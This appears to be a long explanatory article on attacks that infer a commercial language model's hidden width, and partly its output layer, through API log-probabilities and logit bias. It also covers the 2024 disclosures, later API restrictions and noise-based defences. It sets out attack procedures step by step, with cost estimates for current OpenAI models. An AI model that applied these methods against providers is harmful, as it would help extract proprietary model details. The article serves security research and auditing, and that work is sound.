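| 5,120 | The model barely uses at least 470 of its directions |

Of these, 4,608 requires the smallest error and is the best guess from the published data. It would also explain why the drop came so close to 4,600.

Someone who still had the February 2024 outputs could test this without new queries. If the true width was 4,096 and one output in twelve was faulty, a random selection of 5,000 outputs would contain about 420 faulty ones, and the drop would move down to around 4,516. If the true width was 4,608, the drop would stay where it was. A similar test on the tokens would also be useful, because 504 tokens with consistently wrong scores would raise the rank as much as 504 faulty outputs.

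Later work hasn't settled the question. In April 2024, the slides *How to Find ChatGPT’s Hidden Size, and Other Low-rank Logit Tricks* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) still labelled the model's spectrum "d ≈ 4096". By June 2025 all three had moved to the higher figure, co-writing a paper with Nazir and colleagues that used a width of "around 4600" to calculate the cost of reconstructing hidden prompts from gpt-3.5-turbo. That October, the paper in which Finlayson and colleagues used the price of babbage-002 gave 4,650 as an estimated upper limit for gpt-3.5-turbo and a "confirmed" 1,536 for babbage-002.

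Neither of the 2025 papers reports a new measurement. Both use the number to estimate the cost of an attack, and a high figure is the cautious choice for that. So they don't correct the 4,096 figure, but they do suggest that the researchers no longer rely on it.

*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* gives a much larger width for GPT-3.5, about 12,288, and marks it as an estimate. The figure presumably comes from GPT-3, which has that width. It can't be right for the version that Finlayson and colleagues measured, unless most of that model's directions were unused. With a width of 12,288, the nearly 6,000 outputs they collected would normally have been linearly independent, and the singular values would not have dropped at 4,600.

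The number that OpenAI confirmed to Carlini and colleagues might settle the hidden width of gpt-3.5-turbo, but they agreed to withhold it and deleted their data. It might also not apply to the right version of the model. Carlini and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and Finlayson and colleagues note that OpenAI may have changed the size of gpt-3.5-turbo over time.

### What was shown for Google's PaLM-2?

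All five models in Carlini and colleagues' results are OpenAI's. They published no width, singular values or query costs for Google's PaLM-2, even though nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind. Their abstract names PaLM-2 alongside ChatGPT, and their blog post introduces the work as showing that it was possible to steal part of either model.

Carlini and colleagues base their case for PaLM-2 on its API, which offered the features the attack needs. Google also changed the API after they reported the problem. Together, these facts make it likely that the attack would have worked, provided that PaLM-2 ended in an ordinary linear layer narrower than its vocabulary size. Outsiders couldn't check this because Google had not published the architecture. The same applies to GPT-4, which Carlini and colleagues also list among the exposed models but did not measure.

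Some summaries of the paper overstate its results. For example, TWIML AI's page for the podcast interview *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini* describes the last layers of ChatGPT and PaLM-2 as stolen. But the researchers extracted only the width of ChatGPT's gpt-3.5-turbo models and nothing from PaLM-2. The last layers they did extract belonged to ada and babbage, two much smaller and older models.

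### How the providers learned of it

The idea existed for several years before anyone used it on a commercial model. Most of the dates below come from a blog post by Carlini and colleagues.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Carlini and colleagues think of the attack but see no interesting use for it |
| October 2023 | They realise that it would work on the APIs of production models |
| November 2023 | They build a proof of concept |
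| December 2023 | They notify every provider they know to be exposed, and several others |
| 1–19 February 2024 | Finlayson and colleagues collect their outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo |
| Around the start of March 2024 | Google changes its API, after a 90-day disclosure period |
| 3 March 2024 | OpenAI changes its API |
| Later in March 2024 | Both groups publish |

Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a problem before describing it publicly. Carlini and colleagues also notified popular services that weren't vulnerable to their attack, in case a variant worked on them. OpenAI and Google both made the attack more expensive by limiting how customers could combine logit bias with log-probabilities.

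OpenAI's customers noticed the change. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user reported that code that had worked a month earlier no longer had the same effect. According to the thread, the difference began on 3 March, the date given in the blog post.

Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness independently and collected their data while the providers were still working on a fix. Carlini and colleagues cite this as a reason for publishing. They argue that if two groups of academics could discover the attack within months of each other, malicious users probably could too, even if nobody wrote about it. In the April 2024 slides, after both companies had acted, Finlayson and colleagues still recommended doing nothing because the method is useful for checking on providers.

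## Which API restrictions stop it, and what do providers allow now?

An API that shows only the 20 most likely tokens doesn't give an outsider enough scores to find a model's width. For a model of width 4,096, each new prompt adds 4,096 unknown hidden numbers and only 20 measurements, so sending more prompts never reveals the width. Logit bias solves this problem by letting the user choose which tokens appear. For this reason, nearly all the API restrictions that Carlini and colleagues propose limit logit bias in some way.

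### Removing logit bias

The simplest restriction is to remove the option. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues expected this to work because they knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. An outsider would see a token's score only if the token was among the likeliest or the model happened to generate it. Ellis and colleagues have since built a less precise attack that uses the scores of tokens the model happens to generate.

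Without logit bias, users could no longer block words or force them with a bias of 100, two uses OpenAI describes. Researchers have also used logit bias to imitate fine-tuning a large model. They work out how extra training changes a small model's scores, then add the same changes to the large model's scores.

Providers now do part of this work themselves through structured outputs, which OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists for that model family. The developer supplies a template, and the service makes the answer fit it. This covers fixed formats but not gentler uses, such as making a word slightly less likely.

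### Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens

Carlini and colleagues also suggest letting users ban tokens but not raise or lower their scores. They expect this to prevent their attack, but whether it does depends on how the API calculates log-probabilities. Banning a token is the same as giving it a bias of minus infinity, and one of their own attacks needs only a bias of −1. If the API rescales the remaining probabilities after a ban, the top token's gain reveals the probability $p$ of the banned token:

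$$p = 1 - \exp(y_{\text{top}} - y'_{\text{top}})$$

In the toy example, banning "moon" raises the log-probability of "stove" from −0.4076 to −0.3133. The formula gives 0.09, the correct probability of "moon". Rounding would make the result inaccurate for very unlikely tokens, as it would with a bias of −1.

If the API shows several log-probabilities, the user can get better precision by banning tokens that have already appeared, so that others take their place. For example, if it shows two, banning "table" makes "moon" appear at −2.13 next to "stove" at −0.13, which gives the correct gap of 2. A 300-token limit on the ban list would stop this method, because it has to ban thousands of tokens to reach the unlikely ones. It wouldn't stop the first method, which bans one token at a time.

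A list of forbidden tokens is therefore safe only if the API reports log-probabilities from before the ban, or none at all. Structured outputs carry the same risk. If a template allowed only "stove" and "moon", and the API calculated log-probabilities after applying the template, the user would again see −0.13 and −2.13.

### Separating logit bias from log-probabilities

An API can offer both logit bias and log-probabilities but refuse to combine them in one query, which makes the attack slow and expensive but doesn't stop it. OpenAI used a rule of this kind when it stopped returning prompt log-probabilities in 2023. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack is ten times cheaper when a user can combine the two options. Otherwise the user has to search for each logit from the text alone, which would take about 75 days for a model of width 4,096 at ten queries a second.

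Honest users lose little, because few tasks need both options at once. In classification, a developer might use a bias to limit the answers to "yes" and "no" and then read their probabilities. But if the API shows the top 20 tokens, both words will usually appear without a bias, and the developer can rescale their probabilities.

Under a milder restriction, the API accepts logit bias and log-probability requests in the same query but calculates the log-probabilities as if there were no bias, so the bias affects only the text. The API must then also hide the log-probability of any token that the bias forced into the answer. Otherwise, an attacker could set a bias of 100 on "moon" to make the model write "moon", and the API would report the token's unbiased log-probability, −2.41.

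### Limiting and detecting queries

A provider could also limit the number of biased queries for each prompt. If each query reveals five logits, a limit of 800 queries keeps the total at 4,000, too few for a model of width 4,096. If each reveals 20, the limit has to be about 200. The provider can't base the limit on the model's true width, though, because anyone who discovered the limit could then work out the width.

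The service would also have to count how often customers had sent each prompt. An attacker could get around separate counts for each account by opening many accounts. Carlini and colleagues warn that a count shared by all accounts could be a significant privacy risk. For example, someone could learn whether other people had been sending a particular prompt by checking whether its allowance had run out.

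Detecting the attack from its query pattern would affect most customers less than restricting the API. The attacker sends the same short prompt thousands of times with different logit biases. But Carlini and colleagues note that attackers can often evade existing detectors of this type. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts and mix them with ordinary ones, and a detector strict enough to catch this might also flag honest customers who send many similar queries.

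Google has limited the number of requests per day that can return log-probabilities. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user of Gemini 1.5 Flash reported reaching the limit after three calls. Such a low limit rules out any attack that needs millions of queries, but the user also found the feature "unusable".

### What the providers changed in 2024

OpenAI and Google have limited how logit bias and log-probabilities can be combined, which Carlini and colleagues call the simplest strategy. OpenAI seems to have chosen the milder version, in which the bias no longer affects the returned log-probabilities. That would explain the complaint on its developer forum.

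Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the cost of the text-only method to protect its models. They pointed out that once one person pays the full cost and publishes the output subspace, everyone else can use it.

Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not exposed to the attack in the first place.

### What the APIs offer in late 2026

In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues wrote that most commercial providers now show only the log-probability of each generated token and no longer let users bias logits. API documentation shows more variation, with many services returning no log-probabilities and others often returning up to 20 per token. The table gives the latest information for each service, with its date.

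| Service and models | Logit bias | Log-probabilities per token | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | probably none | none | November 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | unclear | up to 20 with reasoning off, otherwise none | November 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 | unclear | none | November 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | unclear | up to 20 | November 2026 |
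| Microsoft Azure: OpenAI models without reasoning | −100 to 100 | yes | March 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure: OpenAI reasoning models | none | none | August 2025 |
| Google: Gemini on Vertex AI | removed or restricted | up to 20, plus the generated token | July 2025 |
| Anthropic | none in 2024 | none known | March 2024 |
| xAI: all models on OpenRouter | unclear | 5 to 20 | 2025 |
| Weights & Biases: open-weight models | yes | yes, including top alternatives | May 2026 |

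OpenAI's restrictions depend mainly on whether a model is using reasoning, the hidden working-out it writes before its answer. Developers can switch reasoning off for some GPT-6 models but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. When it is on, OpenAI tells them to remove the log-probability and temperature settings from their requests. The limit of 20 and the details for the GPT-5 models come from *GPT All-Model API*, documentation from EvoLink, a company that resells access to OpenAI's models.

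The availability of logit bias is less clear. OpenAI still documented it for its Chat Completions API in May 2026, but Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lists it as unsupported for reasoning models.

For a while, some GPT-5 models behaved as Ellis and colleagues describe. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users tested several models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 returned the generated token's log-probability, but gave a server error when users requested two or more alternatives. This looks more like a fault in the service than a policy, since the error message gave no reason and one user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4.

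By contrast, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives in the Gemini API on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, gives the number of alternatives as 1 to 20. But a developer moving to Google's newer API reported in another forum thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that the new API lacked these settings.

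*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey. It tested OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers and 500 models, and found that 23 percent of the endpoints it could reach (each endpoint is one model served by one provider) returned log-probabilities, between 5 and 20 per token. These endpoints included all of xAI's models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models.

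Ellis and colleagues are therefore right that the large providers have blocked the easy way to infer the width, but the API they describe as typical is less common than they suggest. Returning 20 log-probabilities instead of one makes little difference to the logit-bias attack, since 20 is still far below the width of any large model. Returning none matters more, because the attack that Ellis and colleagues designed requires the log-probability of each generated token. Their attack also works best at a high temperature, and GPT-6 Astra offers customers neither log-probabilities nor a high temperature setting.

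Hidden reasoning would hinder both attacks even if an API returned log-probabilities for the final answer. The model may reason differently each time a user resends a prompt, which changes the final hidden vector, so log-probabilities from different queries can't be combined into one list of logits. Finlayson and colleagues' fix for varying outputs wouldn't help, because it works only when the outputs come from a small number of copies of the model.

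Hosts of open-weight models have little reason to restrict their APIs to hide the width, since it is in the published configuration file. Weights & Biases, for example, lists logit bias and top log-probabilities as settings for the same request.

### Checking confidence and catching silent changes

Log-probabilities help developers judge how far to trust an answer. Google Cloud notes that a low log-probability can be a sign that the model is making something up. Developers often need only the generated token's log-probability for this, so they could still do it with the restricted API that Ellis and colleagues describe.

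Customers can also use log-probabilities to check whether a provider has changed a model without telling them. Chauvin and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x" ten times on each of two occasions, asking each time for a single output token with its top log-probabilities. The log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average each token's values for each occasion and compare the averages. To see whether the difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the 20 answers into two random groups many times and count how often the groups differ by at least as much as the original two.

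They tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, some fine-tuned, others with small random changes to the weights or with some weights removed. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It scored 0.915 overall, where 1 means perfectly separating changed from unchanged models and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two methods that use only the model's text scored 0.878 and 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, against $332 and $146 for the text-only methods.

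Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. Their method flagged about two likely changes a year per endpoint at Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, and just under one at Chutes and Nebius. Some of these may have been hardware or software changes, since the test detects any lasting shift in the outputs but can't identify the cause.

Finlayson and colleagues' method gives more information about why a model's outputs changed. If the output subspace stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. But finding the subspace requires full outputs, which the 2024 restrictions made much more expensive to obtain. Auditors can still use Chauvin and colleagues' cheaper test wherever an API returns top log-probabilities.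 For GPT-6 Astra, they would have to use text alone.

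## Can the width be inferred from one log-probability per generated token?

Yes, but only roughly and with a very large number of queries. Ellis and colleagues' attack, NightVision, sends thousands of prompts up to a million times each and estimates the width from the generated tokens and their log-probabilities, without using logit bias or the log-probabilities of alternative tokens. They tested it on 32 open models that they ran themselves, and the estimated widths were off by 23 percent on average.

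### Getting the same tokens from every prompt

The user can infer the width from singular values only if the matrix has a score for every chosen token under every prompt, and without logit bias the user can't choose which tokens get scores. If one prompt produces "stove" and "table" and another produces "moon" and "lamp", their scores fall in different columns, so the user can't compare them.

NightVision therefore tries to make the model write as many different tokens as possible after each prompt. A high temperature helps. A token whose logit is 10 below the top token's is about 22,000 times less likely than the top token at temperature 1, but only about 150 times less likely at temperature 2. Ellis and colleagues used a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI's *Create chat completion* allows.

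Temperature does less when the model is confident. In one of Ellis and colleagues' examples, the 100 likeliest tokens held 95 percent of the probability at temperature 1 and still held 34 percent at temperature 2, against 14 percent for a better prompt. So the choice of prompt matters more, and the best prompts are strings that the model has probably never seen in training. An automated search finds them:

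1. Draw random strings of five characters from groups such as Latin letters, emoji, Arabic, Braille and mathematical symbols.
2. Score each string by the probability of the model's likeliest next token, where lower is better. (A request at temperature 0 should reveal this, because the model then writes its likeliest token.)
3. Change one character at a time in the best string so far, and keep the changes that lower the score. The early rounds also try fresh strings.
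4. Keep the 20,000 strings with the lowest scores.

The outsider then sends each string up to a million times, asks for one token each time, and records every different token with its log-probability. The result is a table with 20,000 rows, a column for each token in the vocabulary and a great many gaps. To get rid of the gaps, the attack repeatedly deletes the row or column with the largest share of them. Here is a small case:

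| Prompt | stove | table | moon | lamp | seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | seen | seen | seen | – | seen |
| B | seen | seen | seen | – | – |
| C | seen | seen | seen | – | seen |
| D | – | – | – | seen | – |

Prompt D is missing four of its five tokens, so it is removed first. That leaves the "lamp" column empty, so it is removed next. The only remaining gap is "seven" under prompt B. This gap is a third of its column but only a quarter of its row, so the column is removed. The remaining three prompts and three tokens have no gaps. Ellis and colleagues call these tokens the common set.

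Pruning discards everything outside the common set, including many scores the outsider has already collected. A method that could work with missing scores might need fewer samples, and Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient attacks may exist.

### How large a common set to expect

To show a width of 4,096, the common set must contain at least 4,096 tokens. Ellis and colleagues prove a theorem about how many samples this takes, on the assumption that every prompt makes the model choose uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the outsider draws $N$ samples for each of $D$ prompts, the expected number of tokens that appear under all the prompts is

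$$V\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{V}\right)^{N}\right)^{D}$$

The outer bracket is the probability that a given token appears at least once for one prompt, and raising it to the power $D$ gives the probability that the token appears for all of them. The actual number of common tokens could fall short of the expected number by chance. But each draw produces exactly one token, so the tokens can't all be scarce together, and a standard probability bound then limits the shortfall. The theorem uses this bound to give a number of samples per prompt that yields a large enough common set with any desired probability.

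With Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary of 128,256 and 20,000 prompts, the formula gives about 1.1 million samples per prompt for a 95 percent chance of getting 4,096 common tokens, and 1.07 million for 1,024. Under uniform sampling, nearly all tokens in the vocabulary become common after about the same number of samples, so the number needed depends on the size of the vocabulary and very little on the width.

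Real models' output distributions are far from uniform, even at temperature 2. A second version of the theorem assumes only that each token in some part of the vocabulary has at least a certain probability under every prompt. If that part contains 10,000 tokens and the minimum probability is one in a million, the formula gives about 10 million samples per prompt, ten times the most that Ellis and colleagues used. The number of samples now depends on width, because finding 4,096 tokens that appear under every prompt requires sampling much rarer tokens than finding 1,024.

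Both versions of the theorem give a sufficient number of samples, but fewer may be enough. They require each common token to appear under all 20,000 prompts, whereas pruning can drop prompts where some of those tokens are missing. On SmolLM2 135M, the smallest model in the study, pruning needed fewer samples than the theorem specifies, but only by a small constant factor. More seriously, the theorem guarantees only that the table will be large enough, not that the width will be visible in its spectrum.

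### Finding the width in a smooth spectrum

The next step is to multiply the table by its transpose, which gives a square table called the Gram matrix. Its eigenvalues are the squares of the first table's singular values, so without rounding errors at most $h+1$ of them would be non-zero. The $+1$ accounts for the extra dimension that log-probabilities can add.

The largest-gap rule doesn't work here because NightVision's eigenvalues fall gradually to the noise level. Ellis and colleagues attribute this to having only sampled scores over the common set, but other factors probably contribute. The common set is seldom much larger than the width, so the signal in the last few directions is weak. The prompts are all short random strings selected for their similar effect on the model, so their hidden vectors may also be similar.

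Rounding also blurs the boundary. If the software stores logits in steps of one sixteenth, as bfloat16 does for numbers between 8 and 16, and the rounding errors are independent, the errors alone would produce eigenvalues between almost 0 and about 6.5 in a table of 5,000 prompts by 5,000 tokens. The eigenvalues of the model's weakest directions can easily fall in the same range.

The detector looks for a change in the shape of the curve:

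1. Replace each eigenvalue $\lambda$ with $\arctan(\lambda)$, which can't exceed $\pi/2$, or about 1.571. Eigenvalues of 10,000 and 100 become 1.5707 and 1.5608, while 1 becomes 0.785 and 0.01 stays at about 0.01. The large eigenvalues turn into a nearly flat plateau, and the curve's fall from the plateau to the noise becomes easy to see.
2. Measure the slope of the curve by fitting a straight line around each point, then smooth the result. With 5,000 eigenvalues, each line covers 201 neighbouring points.
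3. Find the first pronounced dip in the slope, where the curve is falling fastest, among eigenvalues no larger than $\pi$. This is the lower end of a bracket.
4. After the dip, the curve levels off for a while. The point where it stops levelling off, among eigenvalues no larger than $\pi/2$, is the upper end.
5. Inside the bracket, choose the point where the curve bends downwards most sharply.
6. Round the answer up to a multiple of 128.

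Ellis and colleagues chose the settings on seven models, separate from the 32 they tested, and did not adjust them afterwards. Only one of the seven has a width above 2,048. The limits of $\pi$ and $\pi/2$ are also fixed, although the size of the noise depends on the precision of the provider's arithmetic and the size of the table. These limits suit bfloat16, which Ellis and colleagues used for every model, but might need resetting for a service that computes its logits at a different precision. The fifth step compares unsmoothed neighbouring values, so in a wide bracket a small irregularity could change the answer a lot.

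### Two models of the same width

Ellis and colleagues show the brackets for OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which both have a width of 4,096. The last two rows of the table follow from the brackets and the rounding rule.

| | OLMo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| True width | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Bracket | 3,585 to 4,730 | 1,655 to 3,077 |
| Possible answers after rounding up | 3,712 to 4,736 | 1,664 to 3,200 |
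| Possible error | 9 percent too low to 16 percent too high | 59 to 22 percent too low |

For OLMo, the sharpest bend was within a few places of 4,096. For Llama, the true width lay well outside the bracket, even with a million samples per prompt, so the detector could not return the right answer. Ellis and colleagues think the attack had not collected enough data for the last thousand or so directions to stand out from the noise. They say the estimate in such cases is only a lower bound on the width.

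An outsider could not tell from a single result which of these two cases applies, since the detector returned a bracket for both models. The best check is probably to run the detector on increasing amounts of data and see whether the estimate settles. In the tests, the average error fell steadily as the number of samples rose. But if the estimate is still rising when the money runs out, the outsider knows only that the width is probably larger than the estimate.

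### Rounding up to a multiple of 128

The last step rounds the raw estimate up to a multiple of 128, because developers tend to choose round numbers for the width. Of the 39 models that Ellis and colleagues used for development and testing, 37 have a width that is a multiple of 128. For a model of width 4,096, rounding up corrects a raw estimate of 4,000 but turns an estimate of 4,100 into 4,224, where rounding to the nearest multiple would have given the right answer. Rounding up is reasonable if most errors are underestimates caused by too little data.

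The correction also helps more when the model is narrow. It can fix an underestimate of up to 127, which is 12 percent of a width of 1,024 but only 3 percent of a width of 4,096.

Two of the 39 models have widths that aren't multiples of 128, so the method can never return them. Even with a perfect raw estimate, SmolLM2 135M's width of 576 would come out as 640, which is 11 percent too high, and SmolLM2 360M's width of 960 would come out as 1,024. GPT-2 XL's width of 1,600, which earlier methods measured almost exactly, would become 1,664. A grid of multiples of 64 would contain all three widths, but would correct only half as large an underestimate.

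### Results on 32 open models

The 32 test models came from the Qwen, Granite, Llama, OLMo and SmolLM families and had between 135 million and 30 billion weights. NightVision found the exact width for 4 of them and came within 10 percent for 12. It was wrong by 49 to 64 percent on the hardest cases, which were dense models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families.

Eleven of the 32 models have a width of 2,048, so guessing 2,048 every time would be exactly right for 11 models, nearly three times as many as NightVision. But that guess would have a mean error of 41 percent, against NightVision's 23 percent, and it benefits from knowing the list of models in advance. NightVision does distinguish narrow models from wide ones, but it is much weaker at identifying the exact width. An error of 23 percent around 4,096 covers about 3,150 to 5,040, a range that includes 3,584, 4,096 and 4,608, all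 of which developers have used.

The average also combines small and large models, whose errors differ. For a group ranging from dense models of 4 billion weights to mixture-of-experts models of 30 billion, Ellis and colleagues report a mean error of about 40 percent, even with the full budget of around 800 billion tokens. Commercial models are mostly at the large end of this range or beyond it. The sample of 32 models is also less varied than it appears, since seven are successive releases of two Granite designs.

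Mixture-of-experts models had a lower mean error, 9 percent, which implies about 26 percent for the dense ones. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this is because each token passes through only a few experts, so the outputs depend on fewer weights and fill the available directions sooner. A simpler possible explanation is that the models differ in width and vocabulary size. All six mixture-of-experts models tested have a width of 2,048 or less, while eight of the dense models have a width of 4,096. Four of the six also have vocabularies of only about 50,000, which makes a common set easier to collect. A fair test would compare the two designs at the same width and vocabulary size. Without that comparison, the 9 percent is weak evidence about large commercial mixture-of-experts models, which are probably wider.

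Ellis and colleagues ran none of these tests through a commercial API; they collected the log-probabilities by running each model on a single graphics processor with standard open-source software. Log-probabilities from commercial APIs vary between identical requests, which Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, attributes to the way graphics processors run the model. Averaging would reduce this variation for frequent tokens, which a million samples return many times. The rarest tokens in the common set might appear only once or twice, so their errors would enter the table with little or no averaging. The detector has to find a faint bend just above the noise, so extra noise would probably make it less accurate.

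### What it would cost

Reducing the error takes between 100 billion and a trillion tokens per model, with a median of about 400 billion. Each request uses around 40 tokens, so the median is about 10 billion requests. At ten requests a second, NightVision would take more than 30 years, compared with five days for the reference-token method.

Providers do allow much higher rates. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists a limit of 40 million tokens a minute on its most capable model for its largest customers. At that rate, 400 billion tokens would take about a week, although a separate limit on the number of requests could make it take longer.

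With reasoning off, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna still meet NightVision's requirements. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed input prices of $1.00 per million tokens for Terra and $0.10 for Luna, so the median attack would cost about $400,000 on Terra and $40,000 on Luna. Output tokens cost five times as much, but they add only a tenth to the bill because each request generates just one. OpenAI also takes 40 percent off eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours, which would reduce the costs to about $240,000 and $24,000.

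An attacker might save more by paying for fewer request tokens. About 31 of the 40 tokens are a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, and Ellis and colleagues include its full cost in every request. The attack could cost less than half as much on an API that adds no such text. OpenAI's API can also return several answers to one prompt, and OpenAI apparently charges for the prompt only once. That would remove most of the cost, but OpenAI's newer models don't support this option.

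By comparison, Carlini and colleagues never paid more than $800 for an exact width in 2024. Ellis and colleagues estimate that NightVision costs 12 to 190 times as much as a logit-bias attack, with a median of about 50. This comparison favors NightVision because it covers only the 23 cases in which NightVision's estimate came within 30 percent of the true width, whereas the logit-bias attack usually finds the width almost exactly.

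It also uses an expensive version of the logit-bias attack, which recovers one logit per query for the whole vocabulary, instead of the cheap reference-token method. For OLMo 2 7B, Ellis and colleagues calculate that NightVision costs 33 times as much as the expensive version. With the same system prompt, it would cost about 3,000 times as much as the cheap one. Removing logit bias and top-k log-probabilities has therefore been a fairly effective defence, even though attackers can still estimate the width.

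The gap narrows for wider models, because the cost of the logit-bias attack grows at least in proportion to the width, while the number of samples NightVision needs per prompt grows more slowly. But Ellis and colleagues tested no model wider than 4,096, and NightVision failed on Llama 3.1 8B, which has that width.

### Text alone, with logit bias

No reply to NightVision or independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest later work, Chen and Gong's *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026), considers the opposite kind of access, an API that accepts logit biases but returns only text. Earlier attacks on such APIs recover the differences between logits but not their absolute level. Chen and Gong show that floating-point rounding also reveals the level.

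The gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers doubles at every power of two, including 32. Suppose that two tokens have logits of 30 and 28 for one prompt, and 29.875 and 27.875 for another. If these are the only two tokens, their probabilities are the same for both prompts. The user then adds 2 to the first token's logit and 4.0000014 to the second's. In exact arithmetic, the second token would win by 0.0000014 for both prompts. For the first prompt, both sums round to 32, so the tokens tie and the software's tie-breaking rule may choose the first. For the second prompt, the sums are just below 32, where the numbers are more closely spaced, so the second token's sum is still larger after rounding and that token wins.

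Such queries recover the exact logits of two tokens in at most 52 requests, provided that the model's scores don't vary between requests and the user knows their approximate range. Adding the differences between logits that older attacks recover gives every logit for the prompt. Chen and Gong recovered the logits for all 128 of their test prompts on Qwen3 0.6B, in each of three popular programs for running models. They also extracted the whole output projection matrix of a small model with 512 tokens and a width of 64, up to a change of coordinates.

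Knowing the absolute level adds at most one dimension to the inferred width, the one that can be lost when an outsider sees only probabilities. The method doesn't work on the APIs that NightVision targets, because they don't accept biases.

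## Can altering the model or its outputs hide the width?

Providers that keep returning log-probabilities can try to hide the width by adding noise to the logits, adding false directions that make the model look wider, or designing the model so that its logits can vary in every direction. Noise strong enough to hide the width of a large model makes its predictions worse, and redesigning the model is expensive. False directions seem to offer the best tradeoff, but the only evidence for them is one experiment on GPT-2 Small.

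### Adding noise to the logits

Rounding already adds a little noise, and even 4-bit quantisation did not hide the width of LLaMA 7B. Deliberate noise can be much larger. In a preliminary experiment on GPT-2, ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues added Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the logits, extracted the output projection matrix again and measured the error. They didn't check whether the width was still visible.

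Khilar did check, using the toy model of width 64 whose hidden vectors fill all 64 directions.

| Noise (standard deviation) | 64th singular value ÷ 65th | Width found | Error in the extracted matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 24,800 | 64 | 0.000003 |
| 0.001 | 2,490 | 64 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 248 | 64 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 24.6 | 64 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 64 | 0.036 |

Each tenfold increase in noise cuts the ratio to about a tenth, because the noise's singular values grow in proportion while the model's hardly change. The error in the matrix also grows in proportion to the noise. But the inferred width was still correct every time, even when the noise was about as large as the logits.

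A width of 64 is unusually easy to find, though. In a table of $n$ prompts by $l$ tokens, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a largest singular value of about $\sigma(\sqrt{n}+\sqrt{l})$. If the logits have a typical size of 1 and vary equally in $h$ directions, each of the model's singular values is about $\sqrt{nl/h}$. With 10,000 prompts, 32,000 tokens and $\sigma = 1$, the noise's largest singular value is about 279. The model's singular values would be about 2,236 for a width of 64, but only about 280 for a width of 4,096, which is roughly the same as the noise. Real models have larger logits, but their singular values are very uneven, so noise can still hide the weakest directions.

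Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) proved in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* that a low-rank signal shifts the largest singular values of a noisy matrix only if its own singular values exceed a critical threshold. Directions below the threshold therefore leave no trace at the top of the spectrum. For independent noise of equal strength in every entry, the threshold is $\sigma(nl)^{1/4}$, or 134 in this example. The theorem assumes a rank far smaller than the table's dimensions, so it is only a rough guide for a width of 4,096.

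When the outputs are noisy, an outsider can estimate the width by counting the singular values above a threshold instead of looking for the largest gap. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, derived a threshold for cases where both the rank and the noise level are unknown. For a square table, it is 2.858 times the median singular value. They chose it to reconstruct the clean table as accurately as possible, which means discarding some real but faint directions, so the count would tend to underestimate the width.

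Noise of this size also affects ordinary users. In the toy vocabulary, the logit of "stove" is 1 higher than that of "table". Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each logit would reverse their order about 24 percent of the time.

### Why the noise has to depend on the prompt

If the provider draws fresh noise for every query, an outsider can repeat each prompt and average the outputs. Averaging 100 repeats cuts the noise to a tenth. Carlini and colleagues therefore simulated noise that stays the same whenever a user repeats a prompt. The noise must also differ between prompts, because adding one fixed list of numbers to every output raises the rank of the output matrix by at most one.

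Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) meet both requirements with a keyed hash in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* A keyed hash is a function that turns any input into a random-looking number that nobody can predict without a secret key. This number seeds the random generator that produces the noise, so the same input always gives the same noise.

Boyle and colleagues borrowed the idea for their noise from text watermarks, which raise the logits of a pseudo-random part of the vocabulary so that someone with the key can later recognise the model's writing. A common watermark takes its seed from the last few tokens of the text. That would be unsafe here, because an outsider could end every prompt with the same few tokens and get the same noise each time. Boyle and colleagues instead seed the noise with a hash of the final hidden vector.

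That choice could cause trouble in a real service, because providers may run copies of a model that round slightly differently, and a hash changes completely if its input changes in the last digit. The same prompt would then get different noise from different copies, so averaging repeated queries would again remove some of the noise. Hashing the complete prompt, which Boyle and colleagues mention as an alternative, avoids this problem.

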